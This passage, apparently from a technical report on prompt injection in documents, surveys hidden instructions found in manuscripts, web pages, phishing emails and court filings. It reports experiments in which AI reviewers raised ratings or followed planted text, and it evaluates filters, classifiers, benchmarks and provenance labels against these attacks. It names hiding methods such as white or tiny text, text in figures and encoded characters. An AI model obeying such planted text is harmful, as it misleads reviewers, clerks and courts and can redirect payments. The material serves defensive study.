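Research on jailbreaking seems to contradict these results, because it often finds that pictures make models less safe. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests written as text with equivalent requests that used a picture. With pictures, refusal rates fell by about 32 percentage points on average in four open models, 26 in GPT-5.4-mini and 22 in Gemini-3-Flash.

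A jailbreak succeeds when the model fails to refuse something its user wants. The user often types a message asking the model to follow the instruction in the picture, which gives that instruction the user's authority. In an indirect injection, the user has not asked for the planted instruction, and the attack fails if the model treats it only as content. *Render Before Reading* resolves the conflict by treating refusal and obedience as separate behaviours, both weaker with images, so that an image helps a malicious user but hinders a third party. Liu and colleagues' permission test fits this account, since the user's typed message supplied the authority that the image lacked.

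Pictures do not always help jailbreaks either, as the Cisco study showed. Typed requests from Balakrishnan and colleagues succeeded 35.6% of the time with GPT-4o and 46.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than four times and twice the best rates for images, respectively. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result for requests placed over unrelated pictures. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, these succeeded 8% to 10.5% of the time, compared with 29% for plain text. Comic strips that the model had to complete worked much better, but written versions of the same stories produced much of the same effect, so the story mattered more than the picture.

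Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusals in ten models depended mainly on the typed query, but the models still refused between about 62% and 100% of the time when the query was neutral and the harmful words were in the picture. Typed safety warnings may also work less well against requests in images. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that a warning cut LLaVA-CoT's harmful answers from 55.6% to 0% for typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for requests in images. These two results are not fully comparable because the typed requests came without any picture, which also changed how the model reasoned.

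Turning an image into text can restore refusal as well as obedience. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, had a model check its own answer and, if the answer seemed harmful, describe the picture in words and answer again without it. For pictures of harmful text, the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 31.7% to 90.3%. The second request also told the model to be harmless and ethical, so conversion does not account for the whole increase. OCR might therefore make an assistant safer against a malicious user but less safe against a stranger's document. The risk from documents matters more in the accounts department, where the clerk is honest.

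### Choosing what the main model receives

According to *CrackedPDFs*, many document systems extract a PDF's text directly and use OCR as a fallback. Such a system may convert a scanned invoice into text even if its main model could have read the image. OCR lets a text classifier check the document, but it may also make the main model more likely to obey any instruction the classifier misses.

A developer could instead give the main model the image and use OCR only for the classifier. The classifier might then miss some words, as in DeepKeep's tests. Which arrangement is safer depends on how well the classifier works and how much more often the main model follows instructions in text than in images. The developer can measure that difference by planting harmless instructions in some of the company's own documents and comparing how often the model follows them in each form, using several kinds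 of instruction and testing each more than once.

Pictionary draws text that software has extracted as images, so it would also draw a sentence hidden in a PDF's text layer. It adds no protection when the content is already an image, such as a screenshot. It also doesn't help against false evidence, since a model can still report a wrong account number that it reads in an image.

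## Hidden text found in papers, emails and web pages

Researchers testing a system wrote almost all the planted instructions described so far. Other people have hidden instructions in documents meant for real readers, and the best-documented examples are scientific manuscripts. Journals and conferences ask researchers to review manuscripts before publication, and some reviewers upload them to a chatbot for an assessment, often against the rules. A request for praise that an author hides in a manuscript may therefore reach a language model.

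### Requests for a good review

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for research papers. The text was white or tiny, so readers would overlook it but many parsers would keep it. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 manuscripts with such instructions, one more than the newspaper had found. Ten contained requests for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three contained an outline for the review to follow, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

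Seven of the manuscripts contained identical hidden text, and Lin suspects that authors copied the trick from each other. One author planned to withdraw a manuscript. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin finds this unconvincing because a trap only has to reveal that a model wrote the review, whereas the hidden text in all 18 manuscripts would have benefited the authors. Teachers who want to catch AI-written essays, for example, hide a request for an out-of-place word in the assignment.

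Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers, including SSRN, or in published, peer-reviewed papers. Examples have since turned up both on SSRN and in published papers. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) described a hidden request in an SSRN preprint. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found it in November 2026 or earlier by searching Google Scholar for typical phrases. The text was in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, and did not appear in the journal version of the paper.

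Retraction Watch also reported that a biomechanics journal had published a paper with a hidden prompt. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, has retracted the paper. The authors confirmed that they had inserted the text, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Their confirmation does not show whether a model ever processed the hidden prompt.

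Conferences began to act against hidden prompts in 2025. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author whose submission a major conference rejected before review because it contained a hidden prompt. The conference's policy had not explicitly banned such prompts, and the author had not realised they were a problem. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did state a rule that year, which Willison (2025) quotes. The rule treats a hidden request for a favourable review as misconduct even though ICML reviewers are not allowed to use language models, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer should refuse it. It allows hidden prompts that only detect whether a reviewer used a language model.

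### Organisers who hide text themselves

ICML's organisers then used the permitted kind of hidden text on their own reviewers. In the PDF of every paper submitted for 2026, they hid an instruction telling any language model writing a review to include two particular phrases (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). Software chose each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they would wrongly flag even one review, and a person checked every flagged review.

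The conference organizers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI at all. They found that 506 of these reviewers had broken the rule in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews the conference received. They deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person reviewing other papers on the authors' behalf had broken the rule.

This is the clearest evidence that language models have followed hidden text outside an experiment. For each of these reviews, someone had given the PDF to a model, the model had followed the hidden instruction, and the reviewer had submitted the model's wording. But the instruction was harmless, and models might be less likely to follow one that tells them to inflate a rating than one that tells them to include a phrase.

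NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used a similar method in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents for reviewing, which made some of the hidden text visible. Auer assumed that the authors had planted it and initially rejected the first paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second one. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers.

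Auer also objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of careless AI reviews. With such traps in use, hidden text in a manuscript no longer proves that its authors did anything wrong, so anyone who searches for it also has to find out who added it.

### Can hidden text change a rating?

Two experiments in 2025 tested whether hidden text could make an AI reviewer more favourable. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) imitated a reviewer who uploads a paper and copies the answer. They added hidden text to the PDFs of 26 papers that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected after review. They then uploaded the PDFs by hand to ordinary chat services, which used their own parsers. Four researchers each supplied a request for a review, and the team repeated each test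 ten times with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o gave the unaltered papers an average score of 7.93 out of 10, which was already high for rejected work. Two hidden requests raised the average further. The tests on other models covered only two of the papers.

| Model | Papers | Average rating, unaltered | With the first request | With the second request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
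| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

Gemini's ratings changed least. Hidden text meant to stop the model from reviewing at all worked in 35% of trials on Gemini, compared with every trial on GPT-4o. Usage limits kept the researchers from testing ratings on Claude Sonnet 4. They did test an instruction to disrupt the review, and a version written for Claude worked in all 40 trials.

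Collu and colleagues had refined the wording of their own hidden prompts by trial and error. When they used the five wordings Lin had found in real manuscripts, GPT-4o's ratings did not measurably change. They concluded that the real examples had not meaningfully affected peer review. That goes further than their evidence, since they tested these wordings on one model and two papers, and nobody knows which models the actual reviewers used. They also showed that hidden prompts can evade keyword searches.

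The other experiment used more papers and models. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, converted 1,000 randomly chosen ICLR 2024 submissions to text with Mistral OCR, a commercial document parser. Ten models then reviewed each paper three times: with no planted text, with a short request for high scores, and with a request for low ones. The table shows how often each model rated a paper "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers did so 43% of the time.

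| Model | No planted text | Request for high scores | Request for low scores | Ratings not on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
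| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Most of the models already favoured nearly every paper, so a request for high scores could hardly improve the result. GPT-5 mini is the most informative case because the share of papers it favoured rose from about half to all. The requests for low scores also show how strongly the planted text affected the results, although an author would have no reason to put one in their own paper.

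The last three models barely reacted, but most of their ratings were numbers that were not on the scale. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make models easier to manipulate. A careless reviewer would probably avoid these three models, because their answers do not fit the review form.

Keuper added the planted text after the papers had been converted, so the main results assume that hidden text survives parsing. In a separate test of this assumption, ChatGPT, the open-source parser PyMuPDF and Mistral OCR all kept white and tiny text when they received the PDF. Gemini's web service did not, and neither did Mistral OCR when it received the page as an image. An OCR product may therefore still pass on invisible text, depending on whether it receives a PDF or an image.

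Simple requests changed most models' verdicts in Keuper's test, but those that Collu and colleagues copied from real manuscripts had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Both results can be correct, because the studies used different models, wording and rating scales. Together they make it likely that some of the real requests would have worked on some chatbots, but they don't make it likely that any particular one did.

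### Newer models and visible rewriting

Agarwal and colleagues tested later models before ICML's 2026 deadline and found that most of the leading ones followed their hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, an overview from September 2026, reports that larger evaluations still found some AI reviewers highly vulnerable and others considerably more resistant. Because vulnerability varies between models, a conference would have to test the one it plans to use.

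Some conferences now officially use AI reviewers. According to Lin, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives every paper an AI-written review without a score, alongside the human reviews, starting with its 2026 meeting. A hidden request in a paper submitted there could reach a model without any reviewer breaking a rule.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tested reworded abstracts that left the science unchanged. The rewording raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The strongest version succeeded in about 38% of all cases and in more than half of the cases where the model had first recommended rejection. Reworking a ten-page paper's abstract took about five minutes and cost $1. Removing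 hidden text would not prevent this, and an editor could hardly tell such a rewrite from ordinary polishing.

### Web pages, advertisements and résumés

People hid text for software to find long before chatbots. Website owners used to fill pages with keywords in the background colour so that search engines would rank them higher, and job applicants did the same in résumés to get past software that counted keywords. Once employers began using language models to screen applications, some applicants hid instructions instead. Hidden keywords can only make a document match more searches, but applicants can use hidden instructions to request anything the model can produce.

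In March 2023, the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information, as Lin recounts. Much of the hidden text planted on the web since then has more serious aims. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes hidden text that the company detected on live websites. Some of it was meant to produce irrelevant output or deter automated copying, and some was meant to make agents promote a phishing site, make payments, leak information or destroy data.

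One web page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page contained instructions for AI ad checkers to approve the ad. Unit 42 reported the page in December 2025 as the first known real-world attempt of this kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in use.

Unit 42 grades attacks from low to critical by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which ones succeeded. A "critical" attack may therefore have had no effect. The injections that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* counted on public web pages may also have had no effect. The study found low rates of compliance in the researchers' own trials, but these do not show what happened when other people's assistants visited the pages.

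Counts also depend on what researchers include. Unit 42's article opens with a visible note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses. A program that counted all text addressed to AI systems would count this precaution along with the attacks.

### Phishing emails

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge the sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open and, in case the recipient ignored it, hidden text that could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent.

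Another of Barracuda's examples closely resembles the accounts department's problem. An invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the summarising model to add an urgent task to change the supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary could pay the attacker.

Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report that any assistant followed the hidden text or that any company lost money through it. Barracuda and Unit 42 both belong to companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to look for alarming examples. They also have access to far more email and web traffic than most researchers do.

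### Two court cases

Court filings provide unusually complete evidence because a judge can question the person who planted the text. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid text in filings to the Connecticut Superior Court, instructing any AI system that read them to agree with the plaintiff and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the case file on paper. Reporters at 404 Media later downloaded the filings and found the text themselves, according to *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

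The plaintiff claimed to have been auditing the court's use of AI, and said that further hidden messages, added after the court's warning, were a joke. Spader did not believe the explanation. On 6 August 2026, he sanctioned the attempted prompt injection by withdrawing the plaintiff's permission to file documents electronically, so future filings would have to be on paper. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes Spader's finding that the text had affected no ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings.

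Connecticut's new court rule on AI did not cover this conduct. It requires people to check what an AI system produces, which helps catch invented citations but does not address documents written to mislead someone else's system. Spader therefore relied on the court's general authority over its proceedings and cited a Brazilian decision.

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará punished two lawyers for hiding a command in an employment claim, according to an article from OAB-MT, a regional branch of the Brazilian bar association. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* adds that the court fined them, and that the lawyers knew Brazilian courts used an AI system to review filings. That system, Galileu, exposed the lawyers by identifying the hidden command while the judge was reviewing the claim.

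### Why the counts are hard to interpret

Almost every discovery depended on a particular clue. Lin and Brown searched for phrases they expected, so they would have missed hidden text with different wording. Auer used an unusual file conversion. Spader was reading on paper, and a judge reading on a screen might have missed the white space. The known examples are therefore probably cruder than those still undiscovered.

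Searches of public papers also miss hidden requests that authors include in the version sent to reviewers and delete before posting the paper publicly. Lin calls the 18 manuscripts a lower bound for this reason. Conference submissions are often private, so outsiders cannot check them. The journal version of Brown's preprint contains no hidden text, which is consistent with such a deletion but does not show which version the reviewers received.

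A successful attack may leave even less evidence. A review that a model has inflated looks like a generous one, and a summary that calls a phishing email urgent looks at worst like a mistake, so the person relying on it has no reason to search the original file. A failed attack is easier to notice if the model mentions the hidden text, as Galileu did. Harm could therefore be common but rarely proven, though the lack of proof is not evidence that it is common.

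ICML's organisers avoided much of this problem because they had planted the text themselves and knew what to look for, but they probably missed most of the AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model said they had used one. The organisers caught 506 people, about 3% of the conference's roughly 17,000 reviewers.

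Those two percentages are not directly comparable. The 3% is a share of all reviewers, including those whom the rules allowed to use AI, while the 22.5% comes only from reviewers who answered the survey. Some respondents may also have used a model only to improve their wording, without giving it the PDF. But the trap could not detect reviewers whose model did not follow the instruction or who rewrote the model's answer, so differences in how the groups were counted probably do not explain the whole gap.

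The 795 reviews give a rough minimum for how often an author's hidden text could have reached a model whose words ended up in a review. To estimate how many reviews authors actually manipulated, researchers would also need to know how many submissions contained hidden requests and how often models followed them. For phishing emails and web pages, even that minimum is missing, because no one outside the companies that run AI assistants can see how often the assistants read planted text.

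## Checking text after conversion

Much of the hidden text in papers and court filings was found by chance. A company that receives files from strangers can look for such text deliberately once its software has extracted the words. The basic rule is to inspect the exact text the main model will receive, after the last conversion, and again after any later change.

Text often changes again after the parser has read it. Other software may translate an invoice, shorten it or split it into passages, then join some of the passages to the clerk's question. A check straight after the parser would miss instructions that become recognizable only after these changes. For example, a classifier trained only on English may pass a Polish sentence that the translator then turns into an English instruction. Two passages that look harmless separately can also form an instruction once software joins them.

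```
Clerk's message ------------------> [prompt filter] ----+

|
Supplier's file --> parser, OCR --> [document filter] --+--> main model --> [output filter] --> clerk

|        |
Tool's result --------------------> [result filter] ----+        +--> [call check] --> tool
```

An output filter checks the answer before the clerk sees it. It may catch a phishing link, but it runs too late to stop a payment that the model has already requested through a tool, so the tool call needs its own check. Tool results also need a check, because a web page or database record enters the main model's input just as the invoice did.

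### What commercial filters examine

Cloud companies sell filters for these positions. All the filters in the table below check typed text, but what else they check varies and changes often. The table draws on Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* (for Amazon Bedrock), and Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields and related products.

| Filter and date of documentation | Documents | Images | Audio | Tool results |
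|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor, called directly (October 2026) | PDF, Office and text files | Separate pictures, but not those inside files | No | If the application submits them |
| Model Armor, through other Google products (August 2026) | Only in Gemini Enterprise | No | No | In several products |
| Bedrock guardrail, through Converse (November 2026) | Not listed | An option in the prompt-attack filter (June 2026) | Not listed | No |
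| Prompt Shields in Microsoft Foundry (June 2026) | Text that the developer supplies as a document | Not listed | Not for audio models such as Whisper | Agents only, in preview |
| Prompt Shield in Microsoft Entra (December 2025) | No | No | No | Not listed |

A scanned invoice saved as a PDF contains an image of the words, so Model Armor presumably finds no text in it. If the company's own OCR later extracts the text, the company has to submit it to Model Armor separately. A developer who uses Model Armor through another product may get less coverage than the overview suggests, since Google Cloud lists text as the only supported format for every such product except Gemini Enterprise.

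Bedrock's guardrail can leave the supplier's text unchecked if the payment assistant fetches the invoice through a tool. If developers mark part of a message for checking, the guardrail generally skips the rest, so marking only the clerk's question would leave out the retrieved passages. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warned in June 2026 that with another interface, InvokeModel, the prompt-attack filter does nothing unless the developer marks some text.

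AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* recommends checking incoming data, each tool call and each tool result. However, its sample code submits tool results under the policies for outputs, while AWS's June 2026 instructions configure the prompt-attack filter for inputs. Developers who copy the code should test whether that filter runs on tool results. The gateway program agentgateway sends tool results to a Bedrock guardrail by default, so the same guardrail can cover different content depending on how an application calls it.

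Microsoft has a separate detector for instructions in documents, but developers may have to identify the document text themselves. In June 2026, Microsoft told users of its older Foundry portal to put special markers around that text, because the default checks covered only the latest user message. Microsoft's preview feature for checking tool results was available only for agents built in its Foundry Agent Service.

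The Entra product has nearly the same name as the Foundry one but works on network traffic. In December 2025, Microsoft said that the Entra product supported only text prompts and truncated long ones. It was then in preview, so these limits may have changed. Entra Diff's *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, recorded a revision to that documentation in August 2026, but it concerned security certificates.

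OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a different kind of check, in which a language model examines each tool call before it runs and judges whether the call fits the user's goal. The model also examines what the tool returns.

### Normalising characters and formats

The same word can reach a filter in several forms. Its letters may be unusually wide, invisible characters may separate them, or the whole sentence may be encoded. Normalisation converts these variants to a single form, so the filter has only one spelling to check. The software typically applies one of Unicode's standard conversions, removes invisible characters, and decodes any formats it supports.

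The main model has to receive the normalised text too. Otherwise the filter checks the normalised copy while the model reads the unchecked original. But normalisation can damage legitimate text. One common Unicode conversion turns a raised 2 into an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102, and removing invisible characters can cause misspellings in languages that need them.

Normalisation only handles disguises its developers anticipated. Model Armor, for example, does not decode encoded text, although language models can often read it. Normalisation also cannot help with a false bank account number written in plain English.

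Microsoft's optional Spotlighting feature complicates the rule because it encodes a document before the main model reads it, so that the model will give the document less weight than the user's request. A classifier might be unable to read the encoded text. The check therefore has to run just before the encoding, and the developer has to make sure that nothing else changes the text after the check.

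### Comparing the extracted text with the page

A comparison check extracts a PDF's text, renders each page as an image and runs OCR on the images. It normalises both texts, aligns them and looks for words or numbers that appear in only one. In Howard's altered quiz, the sixth problem would appear in the extracted text but not in the OCR output. The caption consistency check for shopping agents similarly compared two captions of one picture.

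Because OCR makes errors, a check that requires identical text would flag a large share of long documents, but one that allows a few characters to differ could miss a changed digit in an account number. It makes sense to require exact matches for amounts and account numbers and allow small differences in ordinary prose.

This check misses a false statement or instruction that appears both on the page and in the text layer. It also can't be used on a scan without a text layer, because there is no second version of the words to compare with the OCR output. On such a scan, it can't detect that an attacker has altered the image to make OCR misread it.

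### Classifying injected instructions

A classifier scores each passage on how closely it resembles the injected instructions in its training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the application flags or blocks the passage. Because the classifier takes only text as input, it can check the output of a parser, an OCR engine or a transcriber. For the same reason, it cannot detect whether a sentence was visible on the page, and it is unlikely to flag a wrong amount.

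Training data can make a classifier look better than it is. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises popular public datasets for repeating outdated attacks and pairing them with very simple harmless examples, such as short greetings. Classifiers trained on these datasets often miss newer attacks and flag legitimate instructions that contain suspicious words, such as "please disregard our previous invoice" in an accounts department.

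Some newer tests are harder. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes disguised attacks, data unlike the training data, and a test for detectors that flag too much. It also fixes each detector's threshold in advance. Adjusting a threshold after seeing the test results will overstate how well the detector works. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also studies how classifiers perform when the data changes.

Vendors largely leave the choice of threshold to their customers. Google suggests starting at the medium setting for prompt injection, but at the high setting for Gemini Enterprise. The high setting flags only near-certain cases, so it produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

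### Inspecting the file's structure

A structural check, such as Liu and Ming's split-view scanner, can find text that lies off the page, is too small to read or has no visible colour. When it raises an alarm, it can also show which passage is hidden and how the file hides it.

Legitimate files often have the same structures, though. A searchable scan, for example, usually has invisible text over the page image so that people can select and copy the words. A structural check also misses visible instructions and words that are part of a photograph.

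### The CrackedPDFs benchmark

*CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests whether detectors with access to a PDF's structure can find hidden instructions. It contains 29,322 files made from 4,983 synthetic one-page documents, including invoices, memos and forms. In 9,774 files, software added an instruction that appears in the extracted text but not on the rendered page. The rest are harmless, and many are look-alikes derived from the same documents as the malicious files, so that a detector cannot succeed merely by recognising how the generator made the files.

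The researchers kept all versions of a document together when they divided the files into training and test sets. The test set had 973 malicious files and 1,946 harmless ones. They summarised each detector's performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall (R) is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. An F1 of 1 means the detector flags every malicious file and no others.

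| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a text classifier, given the extracted text | 0.390 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression on structure alone | 0.502 |
| XGBoost on structure alone | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of document features and cleaned text | 0.960 |

Meta's PromptGuard checked the text after conversion, as the rule requires, but flagged only 25.2% of the malicious files. Its scores imply that about 86% of the files it flagged were malicious, so its main fault was missing attacks.

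The hybrid detector flagged 971 of the 973 malicious files (99.8%) and 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (4.0%). Its accuracy on the malicious files and their harmless look-alikes was 95.9%, which means that it flagged about 8% of the look-alikes and almost none of the other harmless files.

A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but the researchers did not trust the score because the model relied on markers that the generator had left in the malicious files. They removed these markers from the text that the hybrid received.

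The hybrid still had an advantage over PromptGuard because it had trained on files from the same generator as the test set. Structure alone gave poor results, so the words must have contributed a lot to the hybrid's score. It is hard to say how much the structure added without a text-only model trained on the same cleaned text for comparison.

Performance also fell for some hiding methods left out of training. For one that spells out a message as an acrostic, the hybrid scored the malicious file higher than its look-alike in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The benchmark excludes scanned documents, attacks through OCR, and attackers who adapt to the detector. Its results for PDFs may also not carry over to real documents from many different programs.

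### The Countermind proposal

*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes putting converted text through the same security checks as typed text. A transcriber would convert speech to text, a parser would collect a document's text, comments and metadata, and OCR would read any pictures inside the document.

Even as described, the design has gaps. For pictures uploaded on their own, it lists checks for known illegal material, faces and nudity, but no OCR. It also does not compare a PDF's text layer with the rendered page, so an altered font would probably get through. Another component attaches a cryptographic code to each message to prove that an approved application sent it and nobody changed it in transit. This would not expose a bad invoice, because the clerk's approved application would submit the file.

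Schwarz describes *Countermind* as conceptual and proposes measuring the attack success rate, wrongly blocked requests and added delay. *Countermind* mentions a prototype and some preliminary timing of one component, but a full implementation was outside its scope. It is useful as a list of inputs to check, but it doesn't show that the checks stop attacks. Schwarz also acknowledges that transcription errors could obscure a malicious command, and that the checks might miss an attack whose meaning emerges only when the model combines a picture with other input.

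### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 105 false alarms for every malicious file it catches. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real share of malicious files.

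| Among one million files | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

About 0.9% of flagged files would be malicious (95/(95 + 9,999)), so the company would get about 105 false alarms for each true one. An accounts department that receives 500 files a day would get about five false alarms every working day and a true one roughly once a month. After weeks of false alarms, the clerk might well dismiss a true one.

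The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one file in 100 were malicious, the same detector would produce about one false alarm for each true one. At the original rate of one in 10,000, the hybrid detector's results in *CrackedPDFs* imply about 400 false alarms for each true one, though real mail probably contains fewer look-alikes than the benchmark.

A company can reduce the burden by sending flagged files to a second detector. If that detector had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, about 100 false alarms and 90 correct alarms would remain among the million files. In practice, a harmless file with an odd layout may trigger both detectors. Requiring both to agree also helps the attacker, who then needs to evade only one.

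The effect of a false alarm also depends on what the application does with flagged files. If it blocks them all, a 1% false-alarm rate means that one in 100 invoices from honest suppliers is blocked. If it instead reads flagged files from the rendered page, or asks the clerk to confirm the account number, a false alarm causes only a short delay.

### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can revise a file until it gets past the filter. The attacker may not learn whether a particular company's filter flagged an invoice, but may be able to buy the same product and test files on it. *PIDS-Bench* and *CrackedPDFs* explicitly exclude attackers who adapt.

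*When Benchmarks Lie* reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They argued that tests with fixed attacks overstate how well defences work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts their attack success rates above 90%. It also reports that Zhan and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight indirect-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

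Later studies support this, with some qualifications. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), PIGuard, a classifier, was among the defences that did best against fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against these defences. However, the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered 40 chosen because they were vulnerable, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of adapting.

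*AutoDojo* (2026) found a smaller effect for the DRIFT defence. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed attacks worked only 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so a low rate on that model is not evidence that a defence works.

A filter can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can get past it. It may stop people who copy an old trick, as seven authors in Lin's study apparently did, and it makes everyone else spend more time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that improving a single kind of detector brings diminishing returns, while adding detectors that work in different ways forces an attacker to evade them all. For example, rewording a hidden sentence might get it past a classifier but would not make it appear on the rendered page. For this to work, the application has to act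 whenever any one detector flags the text, so the detectors' false alarms also add up.

Filters can also show an organisation that someone is attacking it, as Galileu did for the Brazilian court. A single odd invoice may look like a software error, but similar alerts from several departments on the same morning suggest a campaign. Microsoft (2025) connects Prompt Shields to its Defender security product so that companies can see such alerts together. Model Armor can log suspicious text without blocking it.

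Much more published evidence shows that attackers can bypass filters than that filters reveal campaigns. With 105 false alarms for each true one, a campaign would be hard to notice in a simple count of alerts. Logging the sender and the flagged passage would make it easier to find, because files from one attacker are likely to resemble each other more than the false alarms do.

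## Provenance labels and limits on what untrusted text can cause

A provenance label records where text came from, which an attacker cannot change by rewording an instruction, even if the rewording gets it past a filter. If software outside the model uses the label to limit what the text can influence, a sentence in a supplier's invoice cannot start a payment, however persuasive it is. But someone has to attach the right label to the invoice, and every later component has to preserve that label.

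### What a label has to record

For a scanned invoice, a full label on the account number might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Attachment to an email from outside the company, with the file's identifier |
| Author | The supplier, according to the email; unconfirmed |
| Conversion steps | OCR of the page image, then extraction by a language model |
| Trust level | Untrusted |
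| Permitted readers | The accounts department |

A payment system would check the trust level in a provenance label. The label's other entries help people investigate, for example by letting them find every invoice that a faulty OCR engine read. The author often can't be confirmed, because a mail server can check which domain sent an email but not who wrote the attachment.

Ordinary conversion loses the record of where text came from. OCR engines, captioners and metadata readers usually return plain strings, which the application pastes into one prompt. Some applications add headings such as "Attached document", but a supplier can type the same words in an invoice. Developers have to store the provenance label separately from the text, where the supplier cannot change it, and make each component pass it on with its output.

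Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that put provenance labels in the metadata of requests and results in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A label can cover a whole result or one part of it, so an email's date can have a different trust level from its text. Programs that don't support labels still work, which makes adoption easier, but they provide none of the protection.

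### How labels combine

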